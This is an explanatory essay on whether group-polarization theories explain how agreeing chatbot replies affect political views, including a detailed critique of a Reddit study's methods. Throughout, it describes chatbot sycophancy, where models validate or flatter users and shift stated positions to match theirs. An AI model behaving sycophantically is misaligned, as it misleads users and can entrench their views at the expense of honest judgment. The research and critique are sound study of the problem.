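# Do the persuasive-arguments and social-comparison accounts of group polarization explain how sycophantic chatbot replies affect online political views?

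## What are group polarization and chatbot sycophancy?

Group polarization is the tendency of people who lean the same way on an issue to lean further that way, on average, after discussing it. Sycophancy, in research on artificial intelligence, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users regardless of the merits of what they said. Social psychologists developed the idea of group polarization in the 1960s and 1970s by observing small group discussions, while the idea of chatbot sycophancy is only a few years old. Both ideas are relevant when someone posts a political opinion and a chatbot replies that they are right.

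A small example shows what the psychologists measure. Five neighbours rate a plan to close their street to cars, on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for). Their ratings are 0, +1, +1, +1 and +2, an average of +1. After talking it over, they rate the plan +1, +1, +2, +2 and +2, an average of +1.6. The group already leaned towards the plan and now leans further towards it. Attitude extremity is the distance of a view from the midpoint of the scale, so the extremity of this group's average has risen by 0.6.

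As Sunstein (1999) points out in *The Law of Group Polarization*, "extreme" is measured against the group's own starting position, not an outside standard of what counts as radical. The people on this street can therefore have become more extreme even though a rating of +1.6 is still a fairly mild opinion.

A group average can also hide which members moved. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, give the example of four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, an average of +1.5. After the discussion, only the dissenter has moved, from −2 to 0, and the average is +2. The group's average has become more extreme although no member has, and the members' average distance from the midpoint has fallen from 2.5 to 2. Lamm and colleagues thought that a good part of the early evidence, though not all of it, came from dissenters giving way like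 this. A chatbot's reply affects one reader at a time, so to learn whether it made that reader more extreme, a researcher has to measure that reader's views and not only a group average.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

Research on group polarization began with a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stoner (1961), in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, tested the common belief that committees are more cautious than their members. Male graduate students of industrial management read twelve dilemmas and advised the person in each. In one, a person with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future. The students gave the lowest probability that the company would prove financially sound at which the person should take the new job. A student who answered 3 in 10 was accepting more risk than one who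 answered 7 in 10. Each student answered alone, then the group agreed on a unanimous answer, and then each student answered privately again.

According to Sunstein, twelve of the thirteen groups moved towards greater risk than their members favoured on their own. Members' private answers also shifted, but less uniformly: 39% became riskier, 16% became more cautious and 45% did not change. Group polarization describes a shift in the average, and many people do not change their views after a discussion.

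Other researchers repeated the result and named it the "risky shift". But some dilemmas, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain, reliably made groups more cautious. When researchers went back to Stoner's data, they noticed that the largest shifts towards risk came on dilemmas where the students had already leaned that way, while opinions that started near the middle of the scale hardly shifted. Discussion seemed to push people further in whichever direction they already leaned, and Stoner had happened to observe this general effect in decisions about risk.

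Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni settled the matter in 1969 by studying attitudes that did not involve risk. They asked French students (140 boys at secondary school, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*) to agree or disagree with statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The students liked de Gaulle somewhat, and discussion raised their average from 0.90 to 1.18. They rather disliked Americans, and that average fell from −0.61 to −1.09. Discussion had made both views more extreme in the direction they already leaned. The groups had to reach a consensus, which might have forced members into positions they did not hold, but Lamm and colleagues note that the shift also appeared in individual ratings taken afterwards.

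Moscovici and Zavalloni's term, group polarization, replaced the older one. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) report in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* that more than 200 studies had found the effect by then, both inside and outside laboratories. They add that it requires group members to lean the same way at the start. When views instead move back from the initial leaning or towards those of the other side, the change is called depolarization.

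Brauer and colleagues also describe the two explanations that most psychologists accept. The persuasive-arguments account starts from the argument pool, which is all the arguments for and against a position that group members could raise. People who lean one way mostly voice arguments for that side, so each member hears some good ones for the first time and shifts further that way.

In the social-comparison account, people's views can become more extreme without their hearing new arguments. People want to hold the views their group values at least as strongly as those around them do. When they learn through discussion that others hold the shared view more strongly than they had supposed, they strengthen their own to match or exceed them.

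### What group polarization is not

In everyday speech, "polarization" usually means a country splitting into two camps that drift apart. Psychologists who study groups use the word for a shift within one group whose members mostly agree. Such shifts can widen the gap between camps. In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop put people with similar racial attitudes into groups to talk, and the gap between the high-prejudice and low-prejudice groups grew. But camps can also move apart for reasons unrelated to discussion, for instance because each follows its own party's leaders. The distance between camps on the issues is usually called ideological polarization. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense when it reports that political comments on the forum site Reddit grew more polarized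 after the release of ChatGPT.

Affective polarization is a separate concept, meaning the dislike and distrust that people feel towards the other side. *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* explains that it can rise while opinions on the issues stay the same or even become more moderate. For example, two people on opposite sides can hold similar views on taxes and still not want their children to marry each other. Political views can also move further apart without hostility rising, and Wang and colleagues believe they found this in comments that were further apart politically but more polite.

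Research on chatbots can go wrong by confusing attitude extremity with attitude certainty. Someone may rate her support for gun control at +2 and say she is fairly sure, then talk to a chatbot and give the same rating but say she is completely sure. Her attitude certainty has increased, but her attitude extremity has not. Psychologists treat both as part of an attitude's strength, and a person who says "now I'm really convinced" could mean either, so researchers have to ask about them separately. Steve Rathje and colleagues did so in a set of chatbot experiments that Iyer (2025) summarizes in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. They asked participants how far they supported gun control and, in a separate question, how certain they were.

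### Sycophancy and the echoing reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. These models tend to agree with users, partly because their training rewards answers that people rate as agreeable. The strength of this tendency varies by model and test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites work in which some models adapted their answers to the user's views, including political orientation, in more than 90% of cases.

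According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the popular definition of sycophancy, from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, is a model's tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. This definition works well for arithmetic, where answers can be checked, but less well for political questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether the minimum wage should go up. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a definition that does not depend on factual error. Under this definition, a chatbot is sycophantic when it affirms the user at the expense of independent judgment or of correction the user needed. Politeness, warmth or genuine agreement alone do not count.

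Suppose Dana writes on a public forum, "The state should raise the minimum wage to $18. Nobody can pay rent here on what the shops pay." A chatbot might answer, "You're absolutely right. Shop wages don't come close to covering rent, and $18 is just common sense." This is an echoing reply, which endorses the original poster's view and adds no argument she did not already have. The chatbot might instead answer, "You're absolutely right, and think about turnover. Staff who earn more tend to stay longer, so the shops would spend less on hiring and training." This second reply agrees just as warmly but also gives Dana a reason that was not in her post.

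Whether an answer is an echo depends on what Dana already knew, not on its length or polish. Three elegant paragraphs on how hard it is to pay the rent would still be an echo. If Dana had thought of staff turnover but left it out of her post, the second answer is also an echo for her, and a researcher who has only the text of the thread cannot tell whether she had.

Neither reply alone proves sycophancy, because the chatbot might have supported an $18 minimum wage whoever asked. One test is to give it the opposite post, from a neighbour who thinks the rise would close half the shops on the street. If it tells the neighbour "absolutely right" too, it is agreeing with whoever posts rather than judging the policy on its merits. Researchers use a similar check for moral disputes, where a model that sides with both parties has contradicted itself. The turnover answer could fail this check as easily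 as the echo could, since a fluent chatbot can find a new argument for either neighbour. Sycophancy and echoing are therefore separate properties of a reply, and an experiment that compares a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one may be varying both the agreement and the supply of arguments.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between substantive sycophancy, in which the model's stated judgment shifts to match the user's, and social sycophancy, which covers praise, validation and softened criticism. "What a thoughtful post" is social sycophancy at most. It compliments Dana but takes no position on wages, so it is not an echoing reply.

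### Where the reply appears, and whose views might move

Dana could get an agreeing reply in three settings. The first is a private chat, where she types her opinion into a chatbot and nobody else sees the exchange. Rathje and colleagues ran their experiments in this setting. The second is a public thread where a chatbot replies under its own name, so Dana and everyone else reading can see that the agreement came from a machine.

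The remaining setting, the LLM-assisted comment, is harder to observe. Marcus, another user of the forum, pastes Dana's post into a chatbot, asks for a response and posts the result under his own name, perhaps after changing a few words. To Dana, it looks like agreement from a person. Reddit keeps no record of who used a chatbot, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate the likelihood that a comment was LLM-assisted from features of the writing, such as its length and how predictable the wording is. The chatbot echoes Dana's opinion even though Marcus is the one using it, and he may have held a milder view than the one he posts, or even a contrary one.

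The reply might change the views of Dana, who wrote the original post, Marcus, who posted the reply, and other readers of the thread. Dana learns that someone or something agrees with her. Marcus has put his name to a political statement he did not wholly write. Other readers see what looks like one more person agreeing with Dana, which might encourage those who share her view and irritate those who do not. A private chat involves only Dana. If a labelled chatbot replies in a public thread, the reply reaches Dana and the other readers, but there is no human author whose opinion could change.

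What people write can also differ from what they believe. To study millions of comments, researchers use a political slant score, which measures how closely a text's phrases resemble those of one party's politicians. If Marcus starts posting a chatbot's sentences, the score of his comments can change even if his opinions do not. Only a measure of his own attitude, such as a survey question he answers himself, could show whether he has changed his mind.

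If a chatbot's reply to a political post agrees with the poster and adds no argument, does it make the views of any of these three people more extreme? If it does, can either the persuasive-arguments or the social-comparison account explain why?

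## Did chatbot-written replies make political talk on Reddit more extreme?

The main evidence that agreeing replies make political talk more polarized comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They concluded that liberal-leaning users' comments became more liberal after the release and conservative-leaning users' comments more conservative. They attribute this to people posting replies written with ChatGPT, which echoed whatever post they answered.

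Wang and colleagues released the current version as an HEC Paris working paper in August 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet. Political comments may have hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, and the apparent effect may come from how the study sorted users into camps. This explanation is consistent with the paper's tables, but it rests on the published numbers alone, and only re-running the analysis on the data could settle whether it is right.

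### How the study measured slant

The data set contains 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 users. Wang and colleagues compared September 2022 through February 2023, the three months on either side of ChatGPT's release, with the same months a year earlier. To keep newcomers from distorting the results, they included only users who had posted at least once between 1 June and 1 December 2021.

The researchers scored the political slant of every comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They based the scores on phrases that one party used much more than the other in the 2021 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates in the US Congress. Democrats favoured phrases such as "gun violence", "affordable care act" and "federal minimum wage", while Republicans favoured "gas prices", "illegal immigration" and "voter id laws". A comment with none of the phrases scored zero.

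Earlier studies used this method on newspapers and Wikipedia articles, which are long enough to contain many such phrases, but the median comment in the Reddit data has 21 words. The slant score is exactly zero at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so at least half of the comments provided no usable information about slant.

The score also measures vocabulary, not position. Someone who wrote "scrap the federal minimum wage" would count as liberal for using the Democrats' phrase. Wang and colleagues give a December 2022 comment as an example of conservative-leaning language, but most of it quotes the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. The quotation includes "federal law enforcement", a phrase on the Republican list.

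Two checks suggest that the score is a weak measure of what a comment argues. The researchers compared it with seven machine-learning classifiers of political leaning, and none accounted for even 0.1% of its variation. By this score, conservative-leaning users also wrote more comments than liberal-leaning users (3.5 million against 2.2 million), which is odd because r/politics has a reputation for leaning heavily left.

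The researchers classified each user by the average slant of everything the user posted between 1 June and 1 December 2021. They labelled users with an average below zero "liberal-leaning", those above zero "conservative-leaning", and the 59.4% who averaged zero "neutral".

### The reported effect

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change from before to after 30 November in the ChatGPT year and subtracts the change across the same date a year earlier. Anything that happens every winter should cancel out, and what remains is supposed to be the effect of ChatGPT. The equation is

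slant = user's own average + b × After + c × Year + d × (After × Year)

where "After" is 1 for comments posted after 30 November and "Year" is 1 for comments from 2022–23. The change in the comparison year is b, the change in the ChatGPT year is b + d, and the reported effect is d, the difference between the two.

The effect size d was −0.0030 for liberal-leaning users, +0.0026 for conservative-leaning users and −0.0003 for neutral users. With this many comments, all three estimates are statistically significant.

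Wang and colleagues call the shift substantial because it would move a median liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because so many comments score exactly zero that even a tiny shift away from zero moves a comment past all of them. The shift of 0.003 is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of slant, a measure of how widely comments spread around the average, which is 0.035.

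### The evidence for echoing

To find out why slant had changed, the researchers estimated which comments were LLM-assisted and paired each reply with the post or comment it answered. They compared each reply's slant with the replier's average over the three months before ChatGPT's release.

LLM-assisted replies leaned towards the side of the post they answered, whichever side the replier usually took. For example, when people who usually wrote like liberals used ChatGPT, their replies were more liberal than their usual comments if the post was liberal, and more conservative if it was conservative. Replies that the researchers classed as human-written stayed close to neutral or leaned only weakly towards the post. The pattern held whether a person or a chatbot seemed to have written the original post.

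A chatbot that agrees with whatever text it receives should make replies more extreme between people on the same side and more moderate across party lines, where the replier ends up sounding a little like the opponent. Wang and colleagues found both effects and argue that the same-side effect was larger overall. They call the pattern consistent with sycophancy.

They also report that comments became less hostile, by about 0.004 on a scale where the average comment scores 0.504.

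### Which year moved?

A difference between two years can come from either year, so the table below splits the main result into its parts, using the published values of b and d.

| Users | Change in 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed (b) | Change in 2022–23, the ChatGPT year (b + d) | Reported effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Neutral | +0.0002 | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
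| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Users' political positions barely changed when ChatGPT arrived. Liberal-leaning users moved left by 0.0001. Conservative-leaning users also moved left, by 0.0003, contrary to the claim that they became more conservative. The large changes came a year earlier, when both groups moved towards the middle. Subtracting those earlier changes from the near-zero changes at ChatGPT's arrival gives a result that looks like a move towards the extremes.

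Regression to the mean is a likely reason both camps became milder in the winter of 2021. When researchers select people for an extreme score that is partly luck, their next scores tend to be closer to average. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents have children shorter than themselves on average, and warns that regression to the mean is easily mistaken for the effect of a programme.

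A hypothetical Reddit user, Priya, occasionally uses phrases from the Republican and Democratic lists, each list equally often. In autumn 2021 she posts five comments. One, about a school shooting, contains "gun violence" and scores −0.10. The other four score zero, so her average is −0.02 and the study classifies her as liberal-leaning.

Priya's expected average is zero in any other season, so she seems to move right by 0.02 between autumn 2021 and the following winter, and not to move between autumn 2022 and the winter after it. The study subtracts the first change from the second and gets −0.02, so Priya appears to have become more liberal because of ChatGPT. Another user whose one partisan phrase in autumn 2021 was "gas prices" would appear to have become more conservative, though neither user has changed.

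Real users do have leanings, so only part of their score is luck. But the study's dates create the same flaw as in Priya's case. The comparison year's "before" period, September to November 2021, falls entirely within the window used to classify users as liberal or conservative, while both halves of the ChatGPT year fall outside it. Giving each user their own average in the equation does not fix this, because the problem is a change over time within the same user.

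This is a known risk with this method. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* notes that matching people on their earlier outcomes can itself cause regression to the mean and create bias. Wang and colleagues grouped users by their earlier outcomes, so their results could be biased in the same way.

### What the placebo tests show

The researchers ran three placebo tests using false release dates for ChatGPT. If the method is sound, these tests should show no effect. With the date moved back one year, the estimates were +0.0033 for liberal-leaning users and −0.0030 for conservative-leaning users, as large as the main result and in the opposite direction.

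Wang and colleagues argue that this supports their conclusion, because if the camps were moving together before ChatGPT, a general trend towards polarization on Reddit cannot explain why they moved apart after it. Among the study's limitations, they describe the result as "a relative deviation from the baseline trend rather than an absolute divergence". On this account, users would normally have drifted towards the middle in winter, as they did in 2021, but ChatGPT prevented it.

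That account holds only if the drift happens regularly in winter. The one-year placebo checks this by comparing 2021–22 with the winter before, when the two camps moved by only −0.0003 and −0.0001. The winter of 2020–21 is a single comparison, and an unusual one, with a presidential election and the attack on the Capitol. But on the published evidence, the drift happened only once, in the winter after users were sorted.

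The other placebo tests make regression to the mean even more plausible. One moves the date to 30 May 2022 and another to 8 November 2022, the day of the midterm elections, and each compares its date with the same date in 2021. Adding up the coefficients as before gives the change in slant across seven dates.

| Change across | Where the comments fall relative to the sorting window (June to November 2021) | Liberal-leaning | Conservative-leaning |
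|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2020 | Both sides outside | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| 30 May 2021 | Entering the window | −0.0033 | +0.0018 |
| 8 Nov 2021 | Both sides inside | +0.0009 | +0.0003 |
| 30 Nov 2021 | Leaving the window | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 30 May 2022 | Both sides outside | +0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| 8 Nov 2022 | Both sides outside | 0.0000 | −0.0001 |
| 30 Nov 2022 (ChatGPT) | Both sides outside | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

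Slant becomes more extreme as users enter the window and less extreme as they leave it. At all other times it barely changes, including at ChatGPT's release. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes the same pattern in medicine. Patients tend to join a study when their symptoms peak, so their scores worsen before they enrol and improve by about as much afterwards, with or without treatment.

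The timing of the reported effect also fits regression to the mean. Comparing the years week by week, Wang and colleagues found little difference until 30 November, then an immediate jump. A new product would more naturally have a gradual effect as people took it up. Regression to the mean would produce a jump at that point in the calendar, because the sorting window closed on 1 December 2021.

### The users who seemed to change most

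Chance affects an average of five comments more than an average of 500, so a single phrase can determine the camp of someone who posted only five comments in the window. Regression to the mean should therefore be strongest among people who posted little and among people with the most extreme averages.

Both predictions hold. The reported effect was larger for inactive users, who posted no more than about 20 comments in the window, than for active ones. It was −0.0082 for inactive liberal-leaning users and −0.0022 for active ones, compared with +0.0072 and +0.0019 for conservative-leaning users. The difference was greater between the most extreme third of each camp and the most centrist. Those effects were −0.0146 and −0.0007 for liberal-leaning users, and +0.0112 and +0.0005 for conservative-leaning users.

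Wang and colleagues interpreted the gap between inactive and active users as a sign that inactive users had started using ChatGPT. But inactive users hardly moved in the ChatGPT year, with changes of +0.0002 for liberal-leaning and −0.0001 for conservative-leaning users. The most extreme third of each group changed by +0.0004 and −0.0003 respectively, both slightly towards the middle. If chatbot replies were making committed partisans more partisan, the effect should show up in these most extreme users.

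The robustness checks do not remove the problem, because they use the same window to sort users into camps. One check used a single average per user per day, and another used one per user per month, so that prolific users would not dominate. The effect for liberal-leaning users grew from −0.0030 to −0.0038 with daily averages and −0.006 with monthly averages. This averaging gives more weight to people who post little, whose placement in a camp depends most on chance.

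Even the finding that active users posted more after the release is relative to the previous year's drop. These users posted about 2.3 to 2.6 fewer comments a month after 30 November 2022 than before it. The study reports an increase because they had cut back by more than five comments a month a year earlier. The researchers had selected the active users by how much they posted in the 2021 window.

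Year-on-year comparisons around ChatGPT's release have misled researchers on other questions. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) counted posts in different kinds of Reddit community and repeated their analysis at 66 placebo dates before ChatGPT existed. Communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, seemed to lose 18.3% of their posts after the launch, a highly significant result, but the average loss at the placebo dates was almost identical. The apparent effect came from a long decline rather than a sorting window, but in both cases an effect also appeared at placebo dates, before ChatGPT could have caused it.

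A fairly simple re-analysis could test this for r/politics by sorting users only by their comments from before September 2021, so that the sorting period did not overlap with either year's "before" period. If the camps still moved apart after ChatGPT's release, regression to the mean could not be the whole explanation.

### Could the study tell which replies came from ChatGPT?

The evidence for echoing could be sound even if the main result does not hold, because it doesn't rely on the comparison between years. However, it requires knowing which comments were LLM-assisted, and the tool used to find them was poorly suited to the task.

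Wang and colleagues used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2, a much earlier model than ChatGPT. According to the detector's documentation, it was about 95% accurate on GPT-2's writing when OpenAI tested it on passages of 510 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its developers considered that too low for the detector to be used on its own. It may also be inaccurate on text from ChatGPT, according to the documentation.

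The detector gives each comment a "human probability", but on short, informal posts this score is evidently not the actual probability that a person wrote the comment. Across the Reddit data, the average score was 0.286 and the median was 0.165, which would mean that most of the comments were probably machine-written. But three of the study's four periods came before ChatGPT's release, when practically everyone on the forum was writing their own comments.

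The researchers then treated the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as LLM-assisted, regardless of the true share. An earlier version of the paper describes the cut-off as a 30% probability that a human wrote the comment, but that cut-off would label more than half of all comments as LLM-assisted.

Other estimates of the true share are far lower. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) estimates that 2.36% of Reddit text was machine-written in January 2023 and 2.93% in February. The rate before ChatGPT was about 1.3%, which was probably all false alarms. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found that the share on r/politics peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. They counted only comments of at least 250 tokens that their detector flagged with near certainty, so they will have missed some machine-written comments.

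If chatbots wrote 3% of comments and the detector caught every one, nine out of ten comments in the "LLM-assisted" group would still have come from people. To shift the average by 0.003 on their own, the chatbot comments would each have to be about 0.1 more extreme than the comment they replaced, which is nearly three standard deviations. The effect could be larger only if ChatGPT also changed what people wrote without using it.

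Better detectors also struggle with Reddit comments. Ibrahim and Zaki tested a more recent one on comments of at least 200 characters, longer than most in the r/politics data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the detector scored 0.794 for replies by GPT-4o and between 0.552 and 0.664 for replies by three other models.

Wang and colleagues also looked for other signs of ChatGPT use, and report that inactive users began to write longer, more predictable comments with a lower estimated probability of being written by a human. These results are again differences between years. Within the ChatGPT year, inactive liberal-leaning users' comments became 0.2 words shorter and inactive conservative-leaning users' comments became 0.1 words longer. The estimated probability that a human wrote them rose slightly for both groups, by 0.007 and 0.008. These changes are not evidence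 that many inactive users had started pasting in chatbot text.

### How length could imitate agreement

The group labelled LLM-assisted must still differ from the rest somehow, since its replies leaned more towards the posts they answered. One difference is length, as Wang and colleagues report that comments with a low estimated probability of being human-written tend to be longer. A longer comment has more chances to include a phrase from the lists.

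Suppose any ten words of a political comment have a 2% chance of containing a listed phrase. A 20-word comment then has about a 4% chance of a nonzero score, and a 100-word comment about 18%. The study's short comments would therefore look neutral more often than its long ones, even if the same people had written both with the same opinions.

The phrases a reply uses also depend on the post. A post counts as liberal only if it contains liberal phrases, such as "gun violence", and people who answer it will tend to write about gun violence too. A user who replies "gun violence is a matter for the police and has nothing to do with gun laws" disagrees with the post but is still scored as moving towards its slant. Long replies have room for more of these phrases, so they will seem to echo a post more than short ones do, whether or not they agree with it. The bias may be smaller, depending on how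 the score adjusts for length. Comparing LLM-assisted replies with other replies of the same length and on the same topics would show how much of the echoing remains.

Comment length may also have affected how users were sorted into camps. Inactive users in the two camps wrote comments more than five words longer in autumn 2021 than in autumn 2022, as we would expect if they had entered a camp because of an unusually long comment that happened to contain a listed phrase.

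The echoing is still plausible, because chatbots tend to agree with users and some people on r/politics certainly posted their output. But the one confirmed example of chatbot output that the paper prints is not an echo. A user introduces it as "ChatGPT's take on what Republicans should be thinking" about the stalled election of a Speaker of the House, then pastes in a cautious list of the party's options. The comment scores +0.053, well towards the conservative end of the scale, although it supports neither side.

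### The fall in hostility

The evidence for a decline in hostility is stronger. In the same year-by-year comparison, hostility hardly changed in 2021–22 (−0.0002 for both camps) but fell by 0.0041 and 0.0045 in the ChatGPT year. Regression to the mean is much less of a worry here because the researchers did not sort users by hostility, so there is no reason to expect that users were unusually hostile in the starting autumn.

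The change is small, about 3% to 4% of a standard deviation, and it is not clear that ChatGPT caused it. Hostility fell by similar amounts between allies and between opponents, and it also fell in comments the researchers classed as human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that people became more civil in response to polite chatbot text. But anything else that made r/politics calmer in the winter of 2022 would produce the same pattern. The end of the midterm campaign is one possible cause, although that autumn's comments had been slightly less hostile than those of the autumn before.

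### Phrases, arguments and beliefs

Even if a better analysis confirmed everything in the paper, we still wouldn't know what the replies contained. Wang and colleagues write that the shift does not come from more persuasive or more extreme original content. This claim makes the study interesting for theories of group polarization, but they infer it from how slant follows the post. The slant score measures the use of a party's phrases, so it can't be used to distinguish a reply that repeats Dana's case for a higher minimum wage from one that adds the point about staff turnover. To show that the replies brought no new arguments, someone would have to read a sample of threads and list the arguments in each post and reply.

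The study also doesn't measure how an agreeing reply affects the person who receives it. Its reply analysis compares the chatbot-written replies Marcus posted with his own earlier comments, but doesn't track whether Dana's comments changed after she received the agreement. A study of that effect would take original posters who received echoing replies and compare their comments over the next few months with those of similar posters who did not.

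Marcus's opinions are also unknown, because his slant score can change even if they don't. The moderation across party lines shows how much people's posts can differ from their beliefs. A liberal whose chatbot writes a conservative-sounding answer to a conservative post has probably not become more conservative. By the same reasoning, a shift in slant when the chatbot answers a liberal post is not evidence that the user's views have changed. Posting such a reply might eventually influence the person who posts it, but the study did not measure that effect.

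In experiments, researchers can ask people directly. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for instance, reports that an ordinary chatbot made participants' own choices less polarized, but a more sycophantic version did not.

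## How do persuasive arguments polarize a group, and what do they predict for a reply that adds none?

In the persuasive-arguments account, which the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, discussion changes people's views because they hear arguments they had not thought of. If a reply only echoes the poster's view and adds no argument she lacked, the account predicts that her view will not change.

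That prediction follows from the strong version of the account. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur (1977) held that arguments alone explain group polarization. Their critics Sanders and Baron thought that people shift because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments only make the shift easier. If they are right, agreement without arguments might still have some effect.

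### The argument pool

Nobody thinks of every argument in the pool. Someone considering a higher minimum wage might think of three or four, and their view depends on the balance between those for and those against.

Suppose the pool contains more good arguments for the wage rise than against it. Most people will then know more arguments for the rise than against it, and the group's average opinion will favour it before discussion. The arguments each person missed come from the same pool, so most of those favour the rise too. When the members talk, most of the arguments that are new to each of them support the side they were already on. This would explain why groups usually shift in the direction of their initial lean. It would also explain why some of Stoner's dilemmas made groups bolder and others more cautious, if people can think of more reasons for risk in some situations than in others.

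A group of like-minded people draws on a narrower pool of arguments than society as a whole, and that pool favours the group's side even more. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) makes this point in summarizing Sunstein's work.

Discussion can have this effect only if members know different arguments. In 1974, Vinokur and Burnstein attributed group shifts to "partially shared" arguments, which only some members know before the discussion. Stasser and Titus (1985) draw a similar distinction between shared information, which every member has before the discussion, and unshared information, which only one member has. In a group of three, an argument that one person knows can change the minds of the other two, an argument that two people know can change only the third person's mind, and an argument that all three know can't change any. But the argument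 they all know has the most people who could bring it up, so a group can spend much of its time on arguments that change nobody's mind.

The listener also has to accept a new argument for it to change her view. If somebody told Dana that a higher minimum wage would cure insomnia, the claim would be new to her but would probably not affect her view. If they told her that people need money to live, she would agree, but she would already know it.

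Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tested validity and novelty separately, using arguments that people had produced in response to dilemmas like Stoner's. They called an argument novel if a person was unlikely to have considered it already. Participants found valid, novel arguments more persuasive than those that were valid but obvious or novel but invalid. In a second study, participants read sets of valid arguments, and their attitudes shifted toward the position supported by the novel arguments, not the one supported by the obvious arguments.

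The second study matters more for echoing replies because it measured attitudes, not just which arguments people found persuasive. It found that novel arguments had more influence than familiar ones. But for the account to predict that an echo has no effect, familiar arguments must have no influence at all, which the study doesn't show.

### Adding up the arguments

In its simplest form, the account treats a person's attitude as a sum:

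attitude = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each w is the weight of one argument the person holds, positive if it favours the position and negative if it opposes it. A convincing argument has a large weight, and an argument the person rejects has a weight of zero. A discussion changes the person's attitude by the total weight of the arguments they newly accept.

Suppose that Dana and two friends, Omar and Ruth, all favour raising the minimum wage to $18. All three worry that small shops could not afford it. Each also has two arguments in favour:

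- Dana thinks that people can't pay rent on current wages, and that better-paid workers would spend more in local shops.
- Omar thinks that staff would stay in their jobs longer, and that wages have not kept up with prices.
- Ruth thinks that fewer people would need a second job, and that a neighbouring state raised its minimum wage without trouble.

If every argument has a weight of 1, each friend starts with a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. After they meet and share everything they have thought of, each holds six arguments in favour and one against, and scores +5. Each now has more reasons to support the rise, though nobody has put pressure on anyone, shown off or reasoned badly. The shared worry about small shops also came up, but it changed nobody's score because they had all counted it already.

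If Omar and Ruth had started with the same two arguments as Dana, all three would have left the meeting still at +1, however long they spent agreeing with each other.

Dana is in the same position when the chatbot only agrees with her and repeats her point about rent. Her score stays at +1, even after ten such replies. If a reply mentions staff turnover and Dana had not thought of it, her score rises to +2.

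Some versions of the account use an average instead of a sum. The table shows Dana's score calculated both ways.

| Dana's situation | Arguments she holds | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 2 for, 1 against | +1 | +0.33 |
| After hearing her friends' four new arguments | 6 for, 1 against | +5 | +0.71 |
| After talking to friends who hold the same arguments as her | 2 for, 1 against | +1 | +0.33 |
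| After an echoing reply | 2 for, 1 against | +1 | +0.33 |
| After a reply that adds staff turnover | 3 for, 1 against | +2 | +0.50 |

The summing and averaging versions make different predictions about weak arguments. If someone holds two strong arguments, each with a weight of 3, and then hears a weak one on the same side with a weight of 1, the sum rises from 6 to 7 but the average falls from 3 to 2.33. On the averaging version, the weak argument therefore makes the case less persuasive. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, varied the number of arguments and their persuasiveness, and found that both influenced how far people shifted. They concluded that a weighted-average version was incomplete because it did not account for the number of arguments.

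This matters for chatbots because they can easily produce a long list of mediocre arguments. If the number of arguments counts, such a list could move someone even if no single argument is impressive. But both formulas give a shift of zero for an echo, which adds no new arguments.

The zero depends on counting each argument only once. If hearing the rent argument again counted as another argument, the echo would raise Dana's sum to +2, just as a new argument would. Burnstein and Vinokur's account doesn't count repetitions, and the 1978 study is the best reason to side with them. But whether repetitions count is an empirical question that the formula can't settle.

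The prediction also depends on who reads the reply. If Dana had already thought of staff turnover, the account predicts that a reply mentioning it will not change her attitude. It may still change the attitudes of Marcus, who posts the reply, and other readers who had not thought of turnover. If the reply only repeats what Dana wrote, it should not change their attitudes either, because they have already read her post.

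### Testing the exchange of arguments

*Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Proietti, 2016) describes the usual experiment on the persuasive-arguments account. Participants consider a choice between a safe option and a risky one, state the odds at which they would switch to the risky one, and write down arguments on both sides. The researchers pass these arguments around, and participants rate how persuasive and novel they are, then state their odds again.

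As Proietti summarizes the results, the number and persuasiveness of the arguments on each side matched the participants' initial preferences, and the persuasiveness and novelty of the arguments they exchanged matched the later shift. Polarization required participants to share arguments, but debating face to face did not increase it. This suggests that written arguments are enough, which makes the account easier to apply to an online forum.

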